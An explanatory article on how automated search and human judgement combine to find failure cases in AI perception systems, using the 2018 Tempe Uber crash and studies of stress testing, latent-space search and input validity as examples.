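# Human-in-the-loop discovery of failure cases in AI perception systems: how people and automated search divide the work

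## What counts as a perception failure, and the four decisions in finding one

A perception model is a program that turns sensor data, usually images, into labels, object boxes, segmentations (maps that assign each pixel to a category) or written descriptions. Automated vehicles use such models to find other road users, and image search and surveillance systems use them too. All perception models make mistakes. In human-in-the-loop testing, developers look for these mistakes with automated search, which can produce thousands of apparent errors, and people judge which errors are real, what they have in common and whether they matter. A fatal road accident in 2018 shows why this judging takes work.

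### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded data and published the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

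The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her. It could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it used the category to predict where the object would go next. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a travel lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It refined these predictions using the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, but discarded that history whenever the category changed.

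| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
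| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system planned to steer around a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact. After another 0.3 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency for the first time. Avoiding the woman now required harder braking than Uber's design allowed. Uber also worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software delayed emergency braking for one second to let it check the hazard or let the operator take over. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

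The system detected her early, so a test that asked only whether the software had found something in roughly the right place might have given it good marks. Whether the error mattered depends largely on parts of the system outside the perception model. The category was still wrong when the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so a wrong label alone did not prevent it from doing so. The damage came from the changes of label combined with the rule that discarded her earlier positions, in a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed both the rule and the design. In the company's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Because the newer software also recognised her as a pedestrian, the simulation does not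 show how much the changes in path prediction would have achieved alone.

Other layers of protection were missing too. Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in autonomous mode. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. If the operator had been watching or the emergency braking had been on, the same series of misclassifications would probably have been logged without a collision.

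### What a tester can see

In an automated vehicle, perception software combines sensor readings into a list of surrounding objects and passes it to the planner, the software that decides how to drive. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) surveys ways of testing perception at this handover. It distinguishes uncertainty about whether an object exists, about its state (such as its speed) and about its category. In Tempe the software had the woman's category wrong throughout, and this also affected its estimate of her state, because each time it took her for a new object, it had no earlier positions from which to work out where she was heading.

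Testing at the handover point is black-box testing. The tester supplies inputs and examines outputs, without access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or internal activations. Sometimes this is the only option, because a sensor supplier keeps its built-in perception software secret.

Some black-box systems return a confidence score with each answer, while others return only the answer. With a score, a tester who gradually adds snow to a picture of a stop sign can see the score fall from, say, 0.95 to 0.60 and tell that the detector is close to missing the sign. Without one, the tester sees "stop sign" at every step until the detection disappears. But the score is the model's own estimate and may be badly off. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a detector that reports 80 to 90% confidence in a set of cases of which only 70% contain a pedestrian. A tester can discover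 that such a detector is overconfident only by knowing from another source where the pedestrians were.

Testers count a false negative when a model misses a real object, and a false positive, or "ghost", when it reports one that is not there. Even these simple counts depend on people choosing a rule for matching the model's boxes to the true ones. A common rule divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover together, a ratio called intersection over union, and accepts a match above some threshold, such as 50%. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and one is shifted 13 pixels sideways from the other, the ratio is 51% and the detection counts as a match. At 14 pixels the ratio is 48%, and testers count both a miss and a ghost, although hardly anyone looking at the picture would notice the difference.

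Average precision combines these counts into one score. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence required for a detection to count usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision summarises this trade-off. Suppose four stop signs exist and a detector returns four boxes which, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The sign the detector never found contributes zero, so the average over the four signs is about 0.69. Benchmarks often then average this score over categories. A missed sign lowers the score by the same amount whether it stood at a busy junction or in an empty car park.

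An embedding represents an image or a text as a list of numbers, with similar items given similar numbers. Software can use embeddings to sort a thousand errors into groups, but the embeddings do not include names for what the members of each group share.

The other idea is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system's developers intend it to work. Uber limited its testing around Tempe to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph, and most weather apart from heavy rain and snow. It also excluded roads with accumulated snow. The software enforced the map limits, and operators were responsible for the rest. Uber did not restrict lighting, so the domain included a street at ten in the evening. It also included people crossing between junctions, since operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

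### The four decisions

Suppose a search tool takes a photograph of a road junction, adds snow to it, and passes both versions to a detector. The detector finds the stop sign in the original and returns nothing for the snowy version, so the tool reports an error. The snowy picture is now a candidate failure, meaning an input on which a tool reports an error that nobody has yet confirmed. Four questions remain:

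1. Is the input valid?
2. Is the output wrong?
3. Does the error belong to a wider weakness?
4. Is the error critical?

An input is valid if a person can recognise it as belonging to the model's task. A picture of a stop sign with a little snow on the lettering is valid because the red octagon is still plain. If editing has turned the sign into a white lump on a post, the picture is invalid, and the detector is not at fault for missing the sign. Measuring how much the pixels have changed does not settle whether a person would recognise the sign. Darkening the whole picture alters every pixel but leaves the sign readable, while a small white patch can hide a distant sign completely. Validity is also separate from the operational design domain. A picture of a readable sign in snow is valid even if the developers never meant the car to drive in snow, though that exclusion becomes relevant later,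 when someone judges how much the miss matters.

To decide that an output is wrong, a tester needs something to compare it with. Software testers call this an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure for telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. An oracle is easy to get for some programs, such as the leap-year checker in Mughal and Bilal's *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), because the calendar rule establishes that 1900 was not a leap year. No such rule covers the appearance of everything a car might meet. Hoss and colleagues point out that rules capture only part of what a pedestrian is, and engineers convey the rest to a model through examples. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) extends this point to machine learning in general,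 where many desirable properties are hard to specify formally and judging them often takes knowledge of the field. A computer therefore has no reference answers to check the output against. If a program could reliably produce them for every picture, developers would put it in the car, unless it were too slow or too expensive to run there.

The snow test needs only a partial oracle. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes the same approach for image search. If an alteration preserves the meaning of a query picture, the results should stay in the original category, and if they don't, that counts as a fault without any human label. Testers call this kind of expected relationship a metamorphic relation. It depends on label preservation, which means that the altered input still has the same correct answer as the original. A picture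 can be valid and still fail this condition. Snow on the left side of a speed-limit sign might turn an 80 into something any driver would read as 30, and a model that output "30" would then be right, even if the stored label was still 80.

Stored labels can also be wrong. Barr and colleagues use "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, but in machine learning the phrase usually refers to labels that people drew or checked. If an annotator overlooked a half-buried sign, a detector that finds it will appear to be wrong. When automated oracles fall short, Barr and colleagues write, the final source of the answer is a human, who brings informal expectations and norms to the task. Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what one would point to in defence of a language model's verdict, and the same question applies here. For the snowy sign, the answer might be the label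 of the original photograph, the word of a person who looked at the new one, or only what another model learned in training, which leaves a sceptic little to check. Once the input has been judged valid and the output wrong, the candidate becomes a confirmed failure.

One confirmed failure is little help in predicting where the next will occur. The detector may have missed the sign because of the snow, but the sign may also have been small, tilted or half behind a branch. Testers look for a slice, a group of inputs that ideally share one describable feature and on which the model may do worse than average. A computer cannot identify the slice from a single picture, because every picture belongs to countless groups and the error does not show which of them is responsible. A black-box tester can only try more inputs, such as snowy signs seen close up or small signs without snow, and compare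 the results. The Tempe investigators could go further because they had the system's internal records and Uber's explanations of its design. They traced the wrong predictions to features of the system that would affect other people crossing between junctions.

Criticality is how much harm or danger an error could contribute to in the situation where it occurs. The detector's output doesn't show this, because it depends on the car's speed, the surrounding traffic and what the planner does with the object list. *Context-Awareness and Interpretability of Rare Occurrences for Discovery and Formalization* (Polavaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes criticality part of the search by looking for "critical phenomena", factors associated with increased criticality in a scene. Uber asked its operators for a rougher judgement. When an operator took over from the system, a tablet showed two icons for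 ten seconds: "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for odd behaviour without a hazard. The missed stop sign could fall under either. Uber's maps already recorded the traffic signs along each route, so the miss might change nothing on a mapped road, but a car without such a map, approaching cross traffic at 45 mph, might enter the junction without braking.

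## How automated search finds candidate failures

In the stop-sign example, the tool made a single change to a photograph and the detector failed. Most search tools make hundreds or thousands of changes and use the result of each test to choose the next. People have to supply three things before such a tool can start. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) lists them for a tool that tests driving systems. The search space defines what the tool may vary and within what limits. The fitness function scores how close each test came to a failure. The oracle divides the tests into passes and failures. For the stop sign, the search space might be the size and density of the snowflakes, the fitness function the detector's confidence score for the sign, and the oracle a rule that the detector's output must still include the sign.

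The fitness function matters because a pass alone doesn't show how close the detector came to failing. If the detector finds the sign under both small and large flakes but is less confident under the large ones, the tool can use that difference to choose large flakes for further tests.

### Changing pixels

The simplest search takes a labelled picture, alters its pixel values a little at a time to lower the model's confidence in the correct label, and returns an altered picture that the model gets wrong. The alterations have to stay small because nobody has labelled the new picture, so the tool reuses the old label and assumes it is still correct (label preservation). Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* that this search stays close to pictures testers already have and leaves large parts of the input space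 untested.

Some models return only a label, with no confidence score for a search to lower. The Boundary Attack, a method for testing image classifiers, works on these models by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong, however distorted. It takes random steps back towards the original image and keeps a step only if the model is still wrong, so it minimises the size of the alteration. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to driving in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They explain that a search starting from the original would make no progress, because a reasonable system tolerates small errors and most first steps would leave it working correctly.

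### Searching the latent space of an image generator

An image generator is a model trained on many pictures to make new ones. It builds each picture from a latent vector, a short list of numbers that represents the picture's main features. One of the generators that Maryam and colleagues tested uses 128 numbers and the name of a class to make a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values. A small change to those 128 numbers can alter an object's pose, colour or style, which random changes to pixels would almost never do.

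Maryam and colleagues search this space with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. It works as follows:

1. The tool obtains a seed, a latent vector whose picture should belong to a known class. Depending on the generator, it encodes an existing labelled picture, or it draws a random vector and specifies the class with a label or a text prompt. If the classifier already gets the seed's picture wrong, the tool drops it.
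2. It makes 25 variants of the seed by adding random noise.
3. The generator turns each variant into a picture, the classifier returns a confidence for every class, and the tool calculates each picture's fitness.
4. In selection, the tool keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness.
5. In crossover, it picks two of the survivors at random, cuts both at the same random point, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. It repeats this until the population is back to 25.
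6. In mutation, it adds fresh noise to every number in the new vectors. If the best fitness did not change in the last round, it doubles the size of the noise. Otherwise it returns to the original size.
7. In clamping, it takes any number that has left the range observed for that generator and moves it back to the nearest limit. Without this step the generator might produce pictures of nothing recognisable.

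The tool then scores the new population and goes round again, until it finds a misclassification or has used up 250 rounds. Its fitness function is:

fitness = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

Suppose the seed image shows a pizza. The classifier gives "pizza" a confidence of 0.62 and its next best guess 0.30, so the fitness is 0.32. After mutation, the confidence is 0.41 for "pizza" and 0.47 for the other class. The fitness is now −0.06, so the tool reports a failure. Nobody has looked at the image yet, and if the mutation has turned the pizza into something else, the classifier may be right. This version of the search also needs the confidence of every class, so it cannot run on a system that returns only its answer.

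The number of failures the tool reports depends heavily on its settings. Maryam and colleagues tried three kinds of generator and two sizes of initial noise, one ten times the other. The table gives their results for one handwritten-digit classifier, which was over 99% accurate on ordinary data.

| Generator | Misclassified with small noise | Misclassified with large noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (learns to compress and rebuild pictures) | 4 of 99 seeds | 99 of 99 |
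| Generative adversarial network (learns to fool a second network that tries to spot fakes) | 8 of 99 | 96 of 99 |
| Diffusion model (learns to turn noise into pictures step by step) | 44 of 87 | 87 of 87 |

The number of failures varied by generator even though the classifier stayed the same, so a raw count is a poor measure of the classifier's quality. People also judge many of the pictures to be invalid tests. The generators differ in speed too. The diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to make a picture of an everyday object. At that rate, a search that used all 250 rounds would take more than three hours to make 6,250 pictures for one seed.

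### Searching the parameters of a driving simulator

In a simulator, the tool varies a description of a scene. In one *SimFusion* test, a pedestrian crosses in front of a car running Autoware Mini, a driving system that the University of Tartu uses on an experimental vehicle. The search varies three numbers: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's speed. The fitness functions reward tests in which the car comes close to the pedestrian at speed, and the oracle reports a failure if the car is still moving when it is less than a metre from the pedestrian. A genetic algorithm selects, recombines and mutates these numbers much as it would a latent vector. The output is a list of settings that people can read and replay, such as a fast car and a slow pedestrian who steps out late.

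A failure in such a test is a failure of the whole vehicle, and the perception model may or may not have caused it. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one simulated drive, and that its output affects what the sensors pick up next. This makes it hard to tell which module first went wrong, or when.

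Simulators that model cameras, lidar and vehicle physics in detail are slow. In a highway scenario, Sorokin and colleagues averaged only 70 detailed tests in six hours. A tester can save time with a surrogate, a small model that predicts the result of a test without running it, or with a simplified simulator that gives the driving system the true positions of surrounding objects in place of sensor data. Simplified and detailed simulators produced the same pass or fail result on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Most of the matching results were passes. When the results differed, the scenario had usually passed in the simplified simulator and failed in the detailed one.

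SimFusion therefore trains a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree, and uses the faster one only when agreement looks likely. In the pedestrian scenario, it found an average of 247 failures per three-hour run, all in the detailed simulator, compared with 76 for a search that used only that simulator. However, it can miss failures. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the faster simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

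### Adaptive stress testing

A simulator can nearly always produce a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road so late that no driver could avoid it. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

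The tester supplies a simulator, a definition of failure and a model of how probable each disturbance is. A disturbance can be anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace. If x₀, x₁ and so on are the disturbances at successive time steps, and s₀, s₁ and so on are the states of the simulation in which they occur, the method tries to

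maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), on condition that the simulation ends in a failure.

Suppose two sequences of three disturbances both end in a crash. In the first, each disturbance has a probability of 0.1, so the sequence has a probability of 0.001. In the second, one disturbance has a probability of 0.01 and the other two have 0.9 each, so the sequence has a probability of 0.0081. The method ranks the second sequence higher because it is about eight times as likely, even though it contains the rarest single disturbance.

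The search uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximize its total score. Because probabilities multiply across steps but scores add, Lee and colleagues score each step by the logarithm of its probability. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus, while one that ends safely loses points equal to the miss distance, such as the distance between two aircraft, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.

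Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to choose disturbances. The algorithm builds a tree of possible sequences, follows a promising branch, completes the run at random, and uses the total score to update its estimate for every choice along the way. It adds a bonus for rarely tried choices to avoid settling on one branch too early. It doesn't need access to the system's internal state. It picks only the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generator, and can replay any run exactly by reusing them.

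*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to perception software that detects vehicles in lidar data, tracks them and predicts their paths, the chain of steps that failed in Tempe. In a small demonstration, each lidar point on one chosen vehicle could vanish with a probability of 0.1. If n of its m points vanish, the probability is 0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ, so each additional missing point makes the disturbance nine times less likely. The most likely failure is therefore the one with the fewest missing points. The search found that removing 15 points from the front of the vehicle, all at one moment, turned its estimated heading by almost 180 degrees, and the software then predicted that it would drive in the opposite direction. For comparison, an attack that deletes the points a detector relies on most removed 112 points, and it needed access to the detector's internal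 features, which a black-box method does not.

The main experiment added simulated rain to 123 recordings of real drives in clear weather. The researchers counted a failure if the software lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than two metres from its true position, or made five path predictions that all ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. They ignored failures that also occurred without rain. In heavy rain, adaptive stress testing found failures in 51% of the recordings, and a random search with the same number of tries found them in 25%. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. The point-deleting attack found failures in 69%, but it removed points from particular vehicles in a way the researchers think is unlikely on a real road.

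All of these failures were tracking failures, because the software lost vehicles before it could mispredict their paths. The researchers therefore ran a separate search for prediction failures. It found them in 29% of recordings, compared with 22% for random search and none for the point-deleting attack. In one case, rain made a car accelerating straight ahead appear to be turning into the test vehicle's lane, which could lead to needless hard braking.

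"Most likely" here means most likely according to the disturbance model, and the single most likely failure does not show how often the system will fail overall. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the method in which an algorithm steers other ships towards one with a collision avoidance system. It distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the total probability of failure. To estimate the total probability, some testers use subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million failure, for example, becomes six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance of following from the stage before. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use such techniques but find them hard to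 apply when a scenario has many parameters.

### A tester made of several agents

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) describes CREAD, which splits the search among three programs, or agents. A "fuzzer" uses a large language model to write traffic scenarios with fog, rain, dusk or darkness. A simulator runs each scenario twice, with and without those conditions. A "validator" compares the two runs and applies fixed rules to decide whether the car's behaviour became disproportionately worse, for instance through a collision or near miss. An "orchestrator" then chooses which scenarios to develop further, favouring those that led to frequent, severe or unfamiliar failures. The agents share their results through a record called a blackboard.

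The researchers compared the full system with two simpler versions, over 50 rounds each in two settings.

| | Full system | Fuzzer and validator without coordination | Fuzzer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, failures per 100 scenarios | 52 | 14 | 12 |
| Highway, collision rate | 13.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Roundabout, failures per 100 scenarios | 52 | 58 | 38 |
| Roundabout, collision rate | 15.7% | 11.5% | 6.8% |

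Coordination made a large difference on the highway. At the roundabout, the uncoordinated pair found slightly more failures than the full system, though the full system had the higher collision rate. Guidance may have helped less there because traffic is denser and even the fuzzer alone found failures in more than a third of scenarios. It is unclear why the uncoordinated pair did so much better than the fuzzer alone at the roundabout, since the pair had no blackboard through which the validator's findings could guide the fuzzer. Chance may account for part of both gaps, because 50 rounds is a small sample and Gu and colleagues report no significance test.

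CREAD used a simple rule-based program to drive the car and did not test a perception model. Its simulator has no cameras or lidar, so the researchers represented fog or darkness by adding errors to the positions and speeds that the car receives. The results are evidence about how to organise a search, but they do not establish whether real fog would cause errors of that kind.

### Mining recorded data

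A test fleet records far more than people can label. Mining tools rank these recordings by how likely the model is to have made a mistake, and people check the top of the list. Because the images come from real drives, they can't have been distorted by a generator. But they have no labels, so a tool cannot calculate the model's confidence in the expected class.

It can still measure uncertainty, for example by the gap between the model's two highest confidences. A picture that scores 0.47 for one class and 0.41 for another has a gap of 0.06, so it ranks as more uncertain than one that scores 0.95 and 0.02. This ranking fails when the model is confidently wrong. A tool can also run two models on the same recording and look for disagreement. If one marks a pedestrian where the other marks empty road, at least one of them is wrong, although the tool cannot determine which. Two models trained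 on similar pictures may make the same mistake, which this comparison would miss. A third signal is disagreement between one model's successive outputs, which would have flagged the Tempe recording.

Lee and colleagues developed a differential version of adaptive stress testing that searches in simulation for disagreement between two systems. It runs both in parallel and rewards the algorithm when one fails and the other does not. A tester could instead collect one system's failures, replay them on an older system and keep those that the older system handles well, but that search would not take the older system into account while it ran. Lee and colleagues used the differential version to compare the new aircraft system with its predecessor. The method can help to show whether an update has made something worse, but it misses weaknesses that both versions share.

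### The limits of search

A search finds what its objective rewards, which may not be what testers want. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a crossing and counted any collision as a failure. In most of the collisions the search found, the car was not at fault. In one typical case, the car slowed down properly and the pedestrian walked into its side. To find collisions where the car was to blame, the researchers changed the objective to count only those in which the car had first broken a set of formal driving rules. With the same car and simulator, the new search found more useful failures, such as one in which sensor noise kept the car from braking at all for a pedestrian in front of it.

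Sadeghi and colleagues show how much the results can depend on the objective. They searched for perception errors that would make a planner crash while keeping the score as high as possible on a standard measure of detection quality, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and direction. In a left turn, the search produced a crash with one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 centimetres. In another scenario, where the car follows a vehicle in its lane, the best result under the standard measure had 148 missed detections. They then added a penalty for losing sight of a vehicle for a long continuous period. Missed detections fell to 63, but the average position error rose from 6 to 55 centimetres, because the search had moved to a kind of error that the new measure penalised less.

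These crashes were also isolated, and many disappeared when the researchers altered the errors slightly at random. The researchers had earlier adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario caused no collision. The search could therefore find failures that random sampling had missed, but it could not show how often they would happen on the road.

Many searches also find the same failure repeatedly, because they concentrate on whatever has already worked. In the pedestrian scenario, Sorokin and colleagues grouped all failures by how the drive unfolded. A search that used a surrogate found 164 failures per run, but its failures fell into only 11% of the groups. A search that used the detailed simulator alone found 76 per run, and its failures covered 60% of the groups. Comparing the two by failure count would therefore favor the search that revealed fewer kinds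 of failure. Corso and colleagues met the same problem and added a reward for collisions in which the vehicles and pedestrians followed paths unlike those already found. That helps only if the measure of difference matches what developers care about, since collisions with quite different paths can have the same cause.

Some failures found in simulation come from the simulator itself. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping system on the same virtual road in three simulators, and the car left its lane in only two of them. Only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator recurred in both of the others. When the researchers ran each test in two simulators during the search and favoured tests that gave the same result in both, 70% of the failures recurred in the third. The improvement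 is partly because those failures had already passed a check in a second simulator. Even a failure that recurs in all three may not happen on a real road, since the simulators may share the same error.

Image generators can mislead a search in a similar way. Clamping keeps each number in a latent vector within its usual range, but the generator may still never have learned to draw a particular combination of ordinary values. A search that rewards only misclassification does not penalize the malformed pictures that result, and may even favor them, because a classifier is likely to misclassify them.

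Finally, a search cannot find failures that depend on something its parameters or simulator leave out. In a *SimFusion* scenario where another car cuts in, six runs of about 600 tests each in a simplified simulator found no failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator. The simplified simulator supplied true positions and simplified the car's movements, so errors in reading the sensors could not occur. Similarly, the pedestrian scenario's three parameters cover only speed and distance, so the search cannot test a pedestrian with a bicycle, as in Tempe, unless someone adds that option. Adding parameters quickly makes the search space too large to cover. With ten values for each, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and ten parameters give ten billion, while six hours of detailed simulation may cover 70.

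## Checking that the test input is valid and the output is wrong

A candidate failure is a real mistake only if the altered picture is valid and still matches its original label. Maryam and colleagues illustrate this with three altered handwritten digits that a classifier supposedly got wrong. One still looks like the 9 it was meant to be, so the classifier made a real mistake. Another is a readable digit, but not the expected one. The third doesn't look like a digit at all.

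Ordinary software can reject a bad input, as when a square-root function returns an error for a negative number. An image classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, so an animal classifier will name an animal even for a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore have people judge whether an input is valid. A picture is valid if someone who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if the picture is unrealistic. For example, a crudely edited photograph of a dog is valid as long as people can see that it is an animal.

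How a test picture goes wrong depends on how the tool alters it. Changes to pixels can add up until little of the picture is left. DeepXplore, which brightens, darkens or covers parts of a picture, turned some digits almost completely white or black. Changes to the latent vector of an image generator are more likely to produce a clean picture of something else. If the lower curve of a 5 closes, it becomes a 6, and a classifier that answers "6" is right. A classifier that answers "3" is wrong, but someone has to relabel the picture to establish this. Studies of label preservation usually leave out both cases, so they may slightly undercount real mistakes.

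### How an autoencoder screens pictures

Checking thousands of pictures by eye is slow, and developers have tried to automate at least the validity check. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It works as follows:

1. Developers train the autoencoder on the same pictures as the classifier they are testing.
2. They pass each test picture through it and measure the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the picture and the rebuilt copy.
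3. They reject the picture if the error is above a threshold.

The autoencoder has only learned to rebuild pictures like those in its training data, so it should make a poor copy of anything else.

Choosing the threshold is the difficult part. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, presented a method known as DAIV that uses a second set of pictures that are certainly invalid, such as photographs of clothes for a digit classifier. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if the validator rejects few digits and accepts few pictures of clothes. Another validator, SelfOracle, comes from research on automated driving and needs no invalid examples. Its users fit a statistical curve to the reconstruction errors of the training pictures and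 choose a tolerable rate of false alarms. If they choose 1%, the threshold is the error that only 1% of ordinary pictures would exceed.

Dola and colleagues applied their validator to pictures of digits and house numbers from three test generators. It rejected 42% of them on average, and every picture from one generator. They also found that invalid pictures can make testing look more thorough than it is. Testers with access to a network's internals sometimes measure neuron coverage, the share of its units that the tests activate. In one example, 100 valid pictures from DeepXplore activated 69% of a small network's units, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the share to 81%.

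The researchers then changed DeepXplore's objective to favour pictures that the autoencoder could rebuild well. For digit classifiers, the same starting images then yielded more than five times as many pictures that the autoencoder accepted as valid, but nobody looked at the pictures to check. The choice of validator also made a large difference. For digits from a generator called DLFuzz, the autoencoder accepted more than half, while another kind of generative model rejected all of them.

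### Comparing validators with people

Riccio and Tonella carried out the missing check on five existing test generators from 2017 to 2021, including their own DeepJanus. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, and DLFuzz adds only faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the numbers inside an image generator. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, bends the lines and turns the result back into pixels.

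Each generator made 100 misclassified pictures from handwritten 5s and another 100 from house-number 5s. Every generator except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to represent photographs, also made 20 from pizza photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people looked at each picture and either chose a label or said it showed nothing of the right kind. The researchers discarded pictures on which the two disagreed about validity.

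| Pictures | Generator | Accepted by DAIV | Valid according to people | Valid pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| | DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 99% | 54% |
| | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51% | 77% | 79% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% |
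| | Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 81% | 46% |
| | DeepJanus | 0% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet pizza | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| | Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Riccio and Tonella report that DAIV and SelfOracle agreed with people's judgments of validity 78% of the time, averaged over the three datasets, and call this a good match. But people considered most of the pictures valid, so a validator that accepted every picture would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

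The validators made mistakes in both directions. Among the handwritten digits on which the assessors agreed, DAIV rejected 138, all of which people had judged valid, and accepted all 19 that people had judged invalid. The original digits have a perfectly black background, so slight noise that people hardly notice behind a digit can produce a large reconstruction error. Similarly, DeepJanus's house numbers were plain black-and-white shapes, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. The validators accepted at most 1% of them, although people could read 61%.

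Both validators were too lenient on ImageNet. They accepted every picture, including all of Sinvad's, though people judged only 60% of those valid. That figure is based on ten pictures, because the assessors disagreed about the other ten. ImageNet contains so many colours, textures and edges that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost anything, so even a jumble of fragments with no recognisable object can have a low reconstruction error.

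An autoencoder also doesn't check whether the label has changed. Averaged over the five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. Sinvad did especially badly. The validators accepted all 100 of its house numbers, and people found most of them readable but agreed on only about six as valid pictures of a 5. Riccio and Tonella think this is probably because Sinvad, unlike Feature Perturbations, does not keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. Checking the label requires a person or a model that can name what the picture shows, such as a vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text).

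### From reported failures to confirmed ones

Maryam and colleagues used 364 human assessors instead of automatic validators for these reasons, again with two for each picture. The assessors checked the output of the genetic search that produced the pizza example, so the results show how many of the search's reported failures they confirmed.

Among the results with the larger noise setting, the diffusion model had both the lowest and the highest share of confirmed failures. For house numbers, the search started from 95 pictures that the classifier got right and reported a failure for every one. Both assessors accepted 22 of the altered pictures as valid, but only 4 of those still showed the original digit, so 4% of the reported failures were confirmed. Both assessors rejected some of the other 73 and disagreed on others. For pizza, the search reported 73 failures. The assessors accepted all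 of these pictures as valid, and 63 still showed a pizza, so 86% of the reported failures were confirmed.

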